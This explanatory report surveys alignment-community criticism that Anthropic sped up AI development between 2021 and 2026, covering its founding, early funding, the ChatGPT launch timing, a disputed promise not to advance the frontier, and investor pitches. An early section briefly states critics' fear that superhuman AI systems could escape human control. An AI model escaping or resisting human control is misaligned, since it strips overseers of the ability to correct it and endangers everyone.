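# Has Anthropic sped up AI? The alignment community's criticism and the company's replies, 2021–2026

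## What is Anthropic accused of, and by whom?

Anthropic is an American company that trains large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, now its main rival, founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing former staff, that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some also cited a personal conflict between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Its 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI for the improvement of humanity, so its stated purpose from the first year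 included building the technology, not only studying its dangers.

According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company has since grown to more than 5,000 employees and had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On 19 November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such offering on record. In the prospectus, it warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a passage highlighted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Critics ask why a company that believes this is building advanced AI so fast, and whether everyone else is building it faster as a result.

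### Why the speed of progress matters

These critics fear that AI systems more capable than humans will escape human control or give a few people the means to do enormous harm. In the worst case, everyone dies. They worry about speed because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable system behave well reliably. Finding out takes years of research, and writing laws and treaties takes years too, while the models improve with every increase in money and computing power. If the powerful systems arrive first, the research will come too late to help.

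Anthropic accepts most of this. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company's fullest early statement of its strategy, said that the computation going into the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and that rapid progress could set off races in which companies or countries deploy systems they cannot trust. It added that Anthropic might prefer a transition lasting centuries but had to prepare for the one it expected. It also said that safety research needs access to the most advanced models, but that the company must make every effort not to hasten dangerous technology in the course of that research. Critics have judged Anthropic by that commitment ever since. The dispute is mostly about whether the company adds to a danger that both sides recognize.

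In this dispute, the *frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is one that trains them. *Capabilities* are what a model can do, as distinct from how safe or controllable it is. Capabilities and safety can be hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, makes the model better behaved but also much easier to sell. Researchers have argued for years over whether inventing it was safety work at all, as Anthropic maintains.

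*Timelines* are estimates of when very powerful AI will exist. To *accelerate* AI, or *shorten timelines*, is to make AI reach a given level of capability sooner. *Race dynamics* are the pressure each developer feels to move faster and take less care because a rival might get ahead.

The hardest of these ideas is the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if Anthropic had not existed or had acted differently. Suppose that a model able to do a scientist's whole job appears in 2029, and that without Anthropic it would have appeared in 2030. Safety researchers would then have a year less to work because of Anthropic, whichever company built the model. But nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, and the company's own pace is a poor guide to how much it changed the date. A firm could double the speed of its research without changing the date if a rival was about to reach the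 same point anyway, and a firm that never led the field could still move the date by a year if it frightened the leader into hurrying.

### Five claims in one

The charge that Anthropic has sped up AI bundles together five separate claims, which come from different years and need different evidence.

The oldest accusation, dating to Anthropic's founding in 2021, is that its founders made the AI race faster by adding a competitor. It gained force in 2023, when Anthropic put Claude on the market. Some critics begin with the founding team's earlier work at OpenAI, where members worked out "scaling laws" (the regular way models improve as they get larger and train on more data) and then led the training of GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The claim fails if other companies would have moved just as quickly without a new rival.

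Critics also say that Anthropic broke an understanding that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The understanding, if there was one, dates from 2021 and 2022, and the alleged breach was the release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. In 2023 the company wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Some people remember the company making a firmer commitment, but only in private conversations.

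Between 2023 and 2026, critics came to see a pattern of Anthropic loosening every rule that might one day slow it down. In September 2023 the company issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules that required stronger safeguards for stronger models. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally if the safeguards fell short. Over the same years it opposed the original version of SB 1047, a California safety bill, and drafted a federal bill that would have overridden many state laws. Readers can check what changed because the documents are public or have leaked, but it is harder to check whether the old rules would ever have stopped anything.

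Critics also accuse Anthropic of lending safety credentials and talent to dangerous work, a claim made throughout the period that became much more prominent in 2026. They say that engineers who would refuse a job at an ordinary AI company take one at Anthropic, and that politicians listen to the company as they would to a neutral expert. They call this safety-washing, which means using safety work, or the language of safety, to make risky development look acceptable. Nolan notes that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. It is hard to say how much that shortened timelines, since some of those people would otherwise have worked for a rival.

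The newest claim, from 2026, concerns *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models, up to the point where people are no longer needed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this the core of the business plan. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. In early November METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, a result covered in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The figure covers only Anthropic's own models, though campaigners often cite it as proof that the company has doubled the speed of AI development. It is strong evidence that using AI to build AI works, but weaker evidence about when the whole field would have reached the same point.

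One of these claims could be true without the other. Anthropic might have broken promises without making AI arrive any sooner, in which case the damage is to trust. It might also have sped up the race by doing its work well, even if it kept every promise.

### The critics

The longest-running criticism comes from writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where people have argued about AI risk since well before the current boom. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members came to rank AI among the most neglected dangers. Forum writers tend to go through Anthropic's record promise by promise, though their tone varies a good deal. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but opens with six arguments in its favour.

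Others want frontier development to stop altogether. The best known is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superhuman AI for two decades. PauseAI and ControlAI campaign for similar ends. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), says he has no confident view on whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that people who take on that responsibility must do everything they can to change the circumstances that force the choice, and that Anthropic's leaders have not done so.

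Policy groups began openly opposing Anthropic later. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the share sale. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the centre's newsletter, put the number of signatories at more than 1,000. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed the statement. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls Anthropic the guiltiest of all the companies pursuing self-improving AI.

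Fewer of the critics are former staff, but their accounts carry particular weight because they have seen the work from inside. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, reached more than 100 million people with posts accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Because the posts accuse both companies, they don't settle how much Anthropic contributed to the race between them. Shaya Zarkesh, who led the team running Anthropic's internal research infrastructure, addresses Anthropic's role more directly. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) summarises an open letter of 1 December in which Zarkesh blames the company's belief that it must stay ahead because no other developer will take the right precautions.

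### The defenders, and how the two sides overlap

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the main case in its defence, which he calls the *race to the top*. He argues that a careful company at the frontier shows that care is compatible with success, and that rivals then adopt better safety practices. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine grievances in October 2026, Amodei replied that this strategy works far better for a company at the frontier, and that Anthropic had lost business by keeping to its principles. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the exchange. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real but still thinks the company's safety culture is inadequate.

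The race to the top rests on a bet that others would build powerful AI if Anthropic didn't. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the document that sets out how Claude should behave, in which Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Outside sympathisers often argue similarly that if everyone who worries about AI refused to build it, people who don't worry would build it instead, perhaps only a little later.

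Current employees are divided. Some defend the company on the forums and say they would resign if it crossed lines they wrote down before joining. Evan Hubinger, who heads its alignment work (the effort to make models pursue the goals their makers intend), has publicly said there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Two current employees replied to Coxon's resignation posts in agreement.

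Many of these people know one another. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, as did Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who funds a large share of the world's AI safety research. Tallinn has responded to criticism of the investment by saying that the founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who for years steered Moskovitz's giving on AI. Few of the people giving evidence are outsiders, which doesn't make them wrong but does affect the evidence. Some critics know what Anthropic's leaders said in private because they were there, or were friends with someone who was. Some defenders own shares, or have pledged shares to charities that fund safety work.

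### The opposite complaint

Other critics accuse Anthropic of taking AI risk too seriously, or of pretending to. They suspect that talk of extinction makes its products sound all-powerful and helps it win favorable regulation that burdens smaller competitors. Coxon anticipated the first suspicion and insisted that the warnings in those posts were not a marketing stunt.

The two complaints rest on opposite premises. People who think Anthropic has sped up AI believe the danger is real and growing, and they usually criticize its lobbying for asking for too little. The other camp thinks the danger is exaggerated and the proposed rules are too heavy. The complaints are easy to confuse because both accuse the company of trading on its reputation for safety, and in November 2026 both camps signed the same statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin,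 2026) notes that the signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who, as Beff Jezos, is the public face of effective accelerationism. That movement wants AI to advance faster, so Verdon can hardly object to Anthropic speeding it up. The number of signatures therefore reflects how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it is a poor guide to how many think the company has brought the danger closer.

### Turning points, 2021 to 2026

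- **January 2021:** The Amodeis and their colleagues found Anthropic.
- **Spring 2022:** Anthropic trains the first Claude and keeps it for research.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and public interest in AI surges.
- **March 2023:** Anthropic publishes its core views on safety and releases Claude.
- **September 2023:** Anthropic issues its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **March 2024:** Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus and presents it as an advance on the frontier.
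- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes SB 1047.
- **September 2025:** Anthropic endorses SB 53, a weaker California law.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone if safeguards fall short.
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns, and Dario Amodei calls for a slower pace at the frontier.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic's draft federal bill leaks, and the company files its prospectus.
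- **5 November 2026:** METR reports that Anthropic's development has roughly doubled in speed.
- **18 November 2026:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement against Anthropic.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading while more than 100 people protest outside its headquarters.
- **1 December 2026:** Zarkesh publishes the open letter to former colleagues.

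## Did founding a second safety-minded company speed up the race?

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016 and became its vice-president of research three years later. His team built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The Wall Street Journal's account of why he left, republished by To Vima (2026), describes both worries about safety and quarrels over power and credit. Amodei did not want Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, involved with the language models. He also learned that Altman had made him and Brockman promises that seemed to contradict each other. When Altman asked him to stay in late 2020, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

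In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo dividing AI companies into two types. He counted OpenAI among the market companies, which tried to improve the world by selling products. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers of the technology. He thought the ideal mix was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. He left with his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues.

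The journalist Karen Hao, whose book on OpenAI covers the same months, reports that the group believed it had to leave at once. The scaling laws implied to them that frontier models would keep getting more expensive to train, so a new company that waited would never catch up. "We're on a clock", one of those who left told Hao. The group intended from the outset to compete at the frontier.

### Who paid for it

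Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million. Anthropic (2021) named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and a non-profit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Amodei said the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term".

About a year later, when it had some 40 employees, Anthropic raised another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of effective altruism's largest donors, led the round. FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares, about 70 per cent of everything the two rounds raised. Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud, thus paid for most of Anthropic's early growth, but he had no part in starting the company and invested only once it was well under way. People often mistakenly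 place him among the first investors. Remmelt Ellen, a long-time supporter of the research programme AI Safety Camp, did so in a September 2025 essay that remains the fullest statement of the case against the founding, then amended the text after Tallinn pointed out the error in the comments.

As Tallinn understands it, the founders sought money from people who feared AI because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and veteran LessWrong contributor, was among several people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities whom Anthropic invited to invest in the first round. Dai suspected that the company wanted their implicit endorsement. Dai also considered whether it might want investors who would hold it to account, but small investors would have held their shares through a pooled vehicle,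 and its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have cast all the votes. The company explained that start-ups commonly do this, which Dai accepted but did not find reassuring.

Dai declined to invest in Anthropic because doing so would have signalled that another AI company was a good idea and that its leaders were likely to be careful enough, and Dai believed neither. That opinion came partly from "The Big Blob of Compute", a private document in which Amodei set out his views. Dai also worried about becoming biased in Anthropic's favour. The company was valued at $1 billion when Dai turned it down, and by the summer of 2025 it was planning a funding round that would value it at $170 billion. Someone asked whether Dai regretted missing out on money that could have done so much good. Dai said no, because it was hard to find anyone to give it to who would not end up making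 things worse.

### Would the money have come anyway?

In the discussion under Ellen's essay, Tallinn replied that the founders could have raised the money elsewhere. In most of the alternative histories he can imagine, venture capitalists fund Anthropic from the start, perhaps on better terms for the founders. Meanwhile, his returns fund AI safety grants. He also argued that his giving is needed most in the worlds where AI moves fastest, which are presumably also where shares in AI companies do best.

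Tallinn was less sure of the overall result. Dai's worry about signalling approval had made him hesitate at the time, and he had discussed it with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. It still isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined to invest. When Ellen asked whether the safety work he funded had made up for the extra competition, he replied that his grant-makers' meetings repeatedly run into uncertainty about whether an action does net good or net harm. He also granted that the criticism is fair if an investor should choose as though setting a policy for everyone who reasons the same way, since all safety-minded investors staying out together might make a difference even if one staying out would not.

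Tallinn acknowledged that his plan also has a practical weakness. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so investing now and giving later works badly if powerful AI arrives soon. Ellen pointed out that grants through Tallinn's main fund had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn said that those figures left out about half of his giving, but that he could not give as freely as his wealth on paper suggested.

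Tallinn is probably right about the money. Investors had backed other groups that left OpenAI, and Ellen came to think that Anthropic could have raised a few hundred million dollars without him. Approval is harder to replace than money. Another contributor to the forum argued that most of Anthropic's early talent went there because safety people seemed to endorse it, and that an investor who criticised the company in public could expect to be shut out of later funding rounds. Tallinn called the effect on recruiting plausible but unclear. Safety-minded investors may also have slowed the company down in one respect, because ordinary venture capitalists might not have tolerated for long its decision to keep the first Claude for research.

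### What the founders had already done

Ellen's main complaint is that Anthropic's founders shortened timelines twice, first by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor, and that nothing they did afterwards could make up for it. He says his essay is not a balanced analysis, and he leaves out the details of Anthropic's safety research because he gives it little or no weight. So even if he is right about the acceleration, he has not shown that it outweighed the benefits.

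Ellen relies largely on Hao for the history. In her telling, some OpenAI researchers wanted to scale up gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to deliver, when a few dozen was considered a lot. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. In January 2020 Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic, with colleagues, published the scaling laws, from which every competitor could estimate roughly what it would gain by spending more. Ellen thinks that anyone who wanted time to work on safety would not have published them. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but did not go through the alleged errors.

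Ellen disputes three of the reasons Amodei's group had for its work at OpenAI. One was that progress was inevitable, because another company would soon have scaled up language models if OpenAI had not. Hao's reporting suggests that it would have taken longer. Google had invented the transformer, the design underlying all these models, but when its head of research proposed after GPT-3 that colleagues pool their computing power for one giant model, the company's leaders did not act on the proposal. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers, and Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many. All of them changed course only after ChatGPT. Microsoft's first billion dollars for OpenAI also depended partly on the scaling work, since Bill Gates opposed the deal until he saw a scaled-up GPT-2 in April 2019. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence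 brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

The guess may be too high. Google had released its own large language model, BERT, before GPT-2 appeared, and by March 2021 Timnit Gebru and her co-authors were warning about a trend towards ever larger models at several companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was also eager to scale up the same design, and Altman and Brockman backed the plan, so the company might have followed the same path a little more slowly without Amodei. Still, even a forum writer who thinks it is good that Anthropic exists agreed with Ellen that releasing GPT-3 "clearly accelerated timelines with no direct safety benefit".

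The group also believed that careful people should build the most capable models first, to have time to make them safe before anyone released them. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale as fast as possible but not to release the result immediately. The plan depended on colleagues being willing to wait, but OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale in June 2020, and Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him. Meanwhile, outsiders were learning how to build similar models from OpenAI's published papers. Ellen adds that the safety work that followed was fairly superficial, and that any company selling a chatbot would have had to do most of it anyway to satisfy customers and regulators. This is the weaker half of his objection, because studying large models also taught researchers how they go wrong. But he is right that the plan gave the group no control over the lead they were creating. Founding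 Anthropic gave them control over their own releases, but not over how rivals would react.

The remaining argument concerned what researchers call a hardware overhang. Chips get cheaper every year whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If developers hold back for years, someone can later buy a lot of computing power at once, and capabilities jump too quickly for anyone to adapt. On this view, it is safer to use the spare hardware early so that progress comes in smaller steps. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic, judged in hindsight that the effect was real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra work the safety community could have done if AI had moved more slowly.

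Ellen replies that using chips creates demand for more of them. Microsoft built data centres to serve OpenAI, and Nvidia, the main chipmaker, raised production. A rough calculation supports him. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a field that waits four years starts with four times as much for the same money. By Ellen's figures, the computing power behind OpenAI's largest model grew 10,000-fold in about three years. Nearly all of that growth came from higher spending, and the really large sums arrived once ChatGPT had shown that there was a market. Waiting would have made a later jump somewhat bigger, but going early helped bring in the money that paid for the next ones. The writer who defended Anthropic conceded that AI chips are further along because of the boom, but still thought that early progress makes the later stages slower. Ellen admitted that he did not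 know how to model the question. Even if the argument held in 2019, it could not justify Anthropic's later growth, because chips were scarce after ChatGPT and there was no spare stock to use up.

The criticism so far concerns what Amodei and his colleagues did at OpenAI. The scaling laws and the GPT-3 paper were already public by 2021, so the founding of Anthropic can be blamed only for what came next. Ellen sees it as the latest turn in a cycle in which each new company wins support as the trustworthy alternative to the last and adds another competitor to the field. Safety-minded investors, including Tallinn, backed DeepMind, which Google then bought. Altman and Elon Musk distrusted DeepMind under Google and founded OpenAI, which received $30 million on Holden Karnofsky's advice. The Amodeis then distrusted OpenAI under Altman and founded Anthropic.

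### Did a rumour about Claude hurry ChatGPT?

The best evidence that Anthropic's existence sped anyone up concerns OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Hao and other journalists have reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot made OpenAI hurry. Reuters published a detailed account in June 2026, carried in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026). Some OpenAI employees were already working on an assistant, and a co-founder, John Schulman, was separately building a chat interface. Managers considered launching the assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. Then in mid-November they heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks", one person recalled. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Reuters credits four people familiar with the matter.

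Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, written within months of the launch, supports much of this. It describes the same plan to wait for GPT-4 and the same sudden change of mind thirteen days before the release. Some executives feared that rival companies would release their own chatbots first. They also thought that quickly releasing a chatbot built on an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve the new one. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the decision in a CNBC interview that OODA Loop excerpted. He recalled a whole executive meeting on whether the tool was worth releasing, with Altman in favour of "just trying it", a reason that doesn't depend on competition.

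The rumour probably affected the date, but it is much less certain that it was the main reason. The accounts agree on the haste and the timing, and the fear of being beaten appears in reporting from long before the two companies' feud became public. But the people who name Anthropic are anonymous, some may have spoken to more than one reporter, and the most detailed account came more than three years after the event.

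Even on the reading least favourable to Anthropic, the rumour brought ChatGPT forward by only three to four months, assuming OpenAI would otherwise have launched with GPT-4 in March 2023. The earlier launch did not advance the underlying technology, since ChatGPT ran on an improved version of GPT-3 and GPT-4 was nearly ready. It did make everyone else take notice sooner. Google's leaders declared an emergency, Meta committed its full resources, and Chinese investors began paying for very large models. If these reactions started a few months early, later and more powerful systems may have arrived early too, though probably by less, since another company working on chatbots might have set off the same rush.

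The episode is awkward for both Anthropic and its critics. Anthropic had trained a strong model and held it back, as its critics wanted, but OpenAI still rushed out ChatGPT because Claude might be coming. Anthropic then felt able to release Claude, starting in March 2023, partly because ChatGPT had made Claude less of an advance over what the public could already use. This could happen without either company being reckless, because their people knew each other well and had parted on bad terms.

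### The plea not to release Claude

Early in 2023, before Claude was on sale, Joseph Miller posted on the Effective Altruism Forum asking Anthropic's staff not to release it. He saw no purpose in a release except to intensify the arms race, and he thought that if the purpose was to fund safety research, the company should say so. A commenter predicted that the release would speed up a contest between Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer.

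The post was poorly received. One reader suspected that people at Anthropic were already weighing such considerations and doubted that an anonymous post was needed. Another disliked the post but wanted somebody to write a longer one, because many newcomers to AI safety thought well of Anthropic by default, based on its links with effective altruism. Miller, who had deleted most of the post, agreed that it was not good but felt that somebody had to say it.

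None of the objectors explained why releasing Claude would be harmless. Still, the plea probably came too late to matter much. ChatGPT had already frightened Google, and a second chatbot from a much smaller company could add only a little to that fear. Miller made a sharper point a year later, when he wrote that the perception of a model often matters more than its actual abilities in pushing competitors to go faster. That fits the events of November 2022, when OpenAI was reacting to a product it had only heard about.

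By then the objection was spreading to better-known figures. Matuschak's *Anthropic* (2023), a page of research notes, preserves a comment by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong. Habryka described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of capabilities work, gaining influence, and then behaving better than everyone else. He did not think the plan was bound to fail, but it required trust in the character of Anthropic's leaders. He felt only slightly better able to judge them than he had been to judge the leaders of FTX, which had collapsed a few months earlier. Without that trust, he wrote, the plan amounted to "adding another player to an AI arms race".

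### Leaving the work to people who worry less

The writer who had conceded the point about GPT-3 did not accept the conclusion. Like other sympathisers, this writer objected to leaving the frontier to people who don't worry, and thought any slowdown from doing so would be a smaller, indirect effect. That raised the question of how much time it would have to save to be worthwhile. The writer accepted that Anthropic's leaders had advanced timelines "by some significant amount", but thought that an ordinary engineer who joined the company would barely change the date and might do a good deal for safety.

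Ellen asked what difference the worried people had made so far. He and Anthropic's defender traced their disagreement to the kind of safety research each thinks can succeed. The defender expects researchers to learn how to make AI safe by working on real systems as they improve, and so thinks a slow final stretch matters more than a late start. Ellen believes that no method will keep a fully autonomous system under control for good. If he is right, having careful people at the frontier achieves nothing, and losing time only does harm. Miller has made the related argument that safety-minded leaders who want to stay in front are almost always forced into the same decisions as everyone else.

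The argument about who does the work is a better defense of working at a frontier company than of founding one. In 2020 Amodei and his colleagues were already at the frontier. When they left, OpenAI lost many of its most worried senior people but kept its models, its partnership with Microsoft and its chief executive. This left its work to people who worried less, which is the outcome the argument warns against. The founders can answer that they had lost the power to change anything. Hao's account supports them to some extent, since several of them told board members that Altman let objectors think they had a say until it was too late to change course. But they could also have left to do safety research without training frontier models, or to campaign for limits on the technology, and neither would have given OpenAI a rival chatbot to worry about in November 2022.

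## Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic held back the first Claude for most of a year, and many people in the safety community took this to be a policy of studying the most capable models but leaving it to others to release them. In March 2024 Anthropic advertised Claude 3 Opus as better than its competitors on most of the common benchmarks, and some of those people felt deceived. Anthropic employees replied that the company had never promised such a policy.

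### What Anthropic wrote

Critics cite one paragraph of the core views that Anthropic published on 8 March 2023. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing. As an example, it said that it had held back the first Claude and had begun to release it now that the gap between Claude and models the public could already use was smaller.

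This commits the company to less than many people remember. The sentence about publishing concerns research papers, not products, and the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. Being thoughtful about demonstrations does not rule any of them out. The account of Claude describes a past decision, but the only reason Anthropic gave for the release was that the gap had narrowed, so a reader could fairly infer that a wide gap would have been a reason to wait. Even that principle would let Anthropic release a model slightly ahead of the field, since the gap had not closed. Six days after Anthropic published this, OpenAI released GPT-4, which left Claude clearly behind.

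Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic explained why it would not stay far behind the leaders. It expected the most serious safety problems to appear only in models close to human level, and it argued that some safety methods work only on large models. It also argued that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. Anthropic said it would soon make "externally legible commitments" on safety. These became the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties Anthropic's limits to how dangerous a model is, not to what rivals have released. If the company had considered staying behind its rivals a commitment, this would have been the natural place to mention it.

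One defender on LessWrong complained that critics were attacking Anthropic over a single offhand line and had even written songs about it. The defender added that people often "wish" to avoid things they fully expect to do. Critics replied that hardly anyone had got the idea of a promise from that line. They said people had heard it from others, many of them at Anthropic, and had looked for it in writing only after Claude 3 came out.

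### What people remember hearing

Dustin Moskovitz is the most important witness, because he had invested in the company and had talked to Dario Amodei directly. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, which followed the launch of Claude 3, a commenter quoted Moskovitz's understanding as a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's original post has since disappeared, though Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, saw it before then. In the comments under Remmelt Ellen's essay in 2025, Arnold reproduced two paragraphs that he attributed to Moskovitz, but somebody else wrote them. Another critic has since reprinted them with the same misattribution.

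Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI closely, also had the story first-hand. In the main LessWrong thread on the launch, *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, Gwern described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT appeared. Gwern came away believing that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. But it would give customers only its second-best models, and it would wait for a competitor to raise the standard before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without speeding up the race. The first two generations of Claude seemed to Gwern to fit this plan. Claude 2 could for a long time take in longer documents than its rivals, but it was substantially weaker than GPT-4. When a reader asked whether Gwern would keep sharing ideas with Anthropic, as Gwern apparently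 sometimes did, Gwern expected to stop for a while.

These two accounts describe different promises. Gwern understood that Anthropic would not release the best model at all, whereas Moskovitz's phrase would allow it to release the best model as long as the improvement was not meaningful.

The other recollections are weaker. The critic who reprinted Arnold's comment reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression as Moskovitz, but this had not been public before and the report included no statement from Singh. Several forum members recalled hearing from people at or close to Anthropic that it would not advance the state of the art. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor wrote in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) that this was definitely the mood at the company around 2022, "although not a hard public commitment", and cited an employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had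 said that Anthropic wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or feeding race dynamics. Amodei came closest to saying this publicly in a 2022 podcast. He thought Anthropic should not race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations' models, but should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. Zvi Mowshowitz remembered hearing many times that the company would follow quickly instead of leading, but could not find a source.

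### What the staff replied

Arnold raised Moskovitz's belief with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some of them told him it had never been an explicit commitment, although it might have described the company's strategic priorities a couple of years earlier. They agreed it was odd that Moskovitz thought otherwise, and Arnold let the conversation move on, which he later regretted.

Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, denied that the company had given even that impression. He wrote in the launch thread that he had tried to understand its strategy before he joined and had never thought it ruled out advancing the state of the art. He remembered a looser strategy, in which Anthropic would think carefully about when to release things and would improve capabilities for the sake of safety research. He later called the affair "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone".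 Oliver Habryka, who had talked to more people about it, offered to bet that Hubinger was wrong and urged him to find out what Anthropic's leaders had promised to whom. Another forum member had heard from a different employee that the idea was widespread in 2022. That member privately sent Hubinger the employee's exact words, which Hubinger thought referred only to general talk about strategy.

The rumours might have been distorted as people repeated them, but Moskovitz and Gwern had both talked to Amodei directly. Their beliefs could still have come from an honest miscommunication. Someone who says that the company does not intend to lead may be describing only its current plan, and a hopeful listener may hear a promise. Gwern was also recalling a conversation from almost a year and a half earlier, after reading Moskovitz's account of his own.

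Arnold listed six possible explanations. The most innocent was that Moskovitz and Gwern had read too much into what they heard. Amodei might also have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, chosen vague words to reassure an important backer, lied, or deceived himself. Arnold considered even poor communication serious in someone who was raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. The employees had told him that Amodei answered hard questions well in internal meetings. Arnold warned them that if Amodei is good at falsely reassuring clever people, their confidence in him is less justified than they think.

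The closest thing to an official answer came in June 2024. In a LessWrong thread on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the next Claude model, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, the company said no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. This is strong evidence about the company's policy in 2024, but it doesn't show what the policy was when Amodei spoke to Gwern.

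### The pitch to investors

Anthropic said much less about restraint to potential investors. In April 2023, a month after it published its core views, TechCrunch obtained some of the company's documents. According to VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, 'industrial capture' is nigh*, they showed that Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. The journalist Eric Newcomer, who had his own copy of the presentation, reported in *Thinking Through the AI Hype* (2023) that Anthropic predicted it could provide a personal tutor, coach or therapist to anyone in the world within three years. Critics most often quote Anthropic's statement to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

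Critics in the launch thread took this as a plain statement that Anthropic was racing. One argued that if Amodei had told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead and told Moskovitz he would avoid any meaningful lead, he must have lied to one of them.

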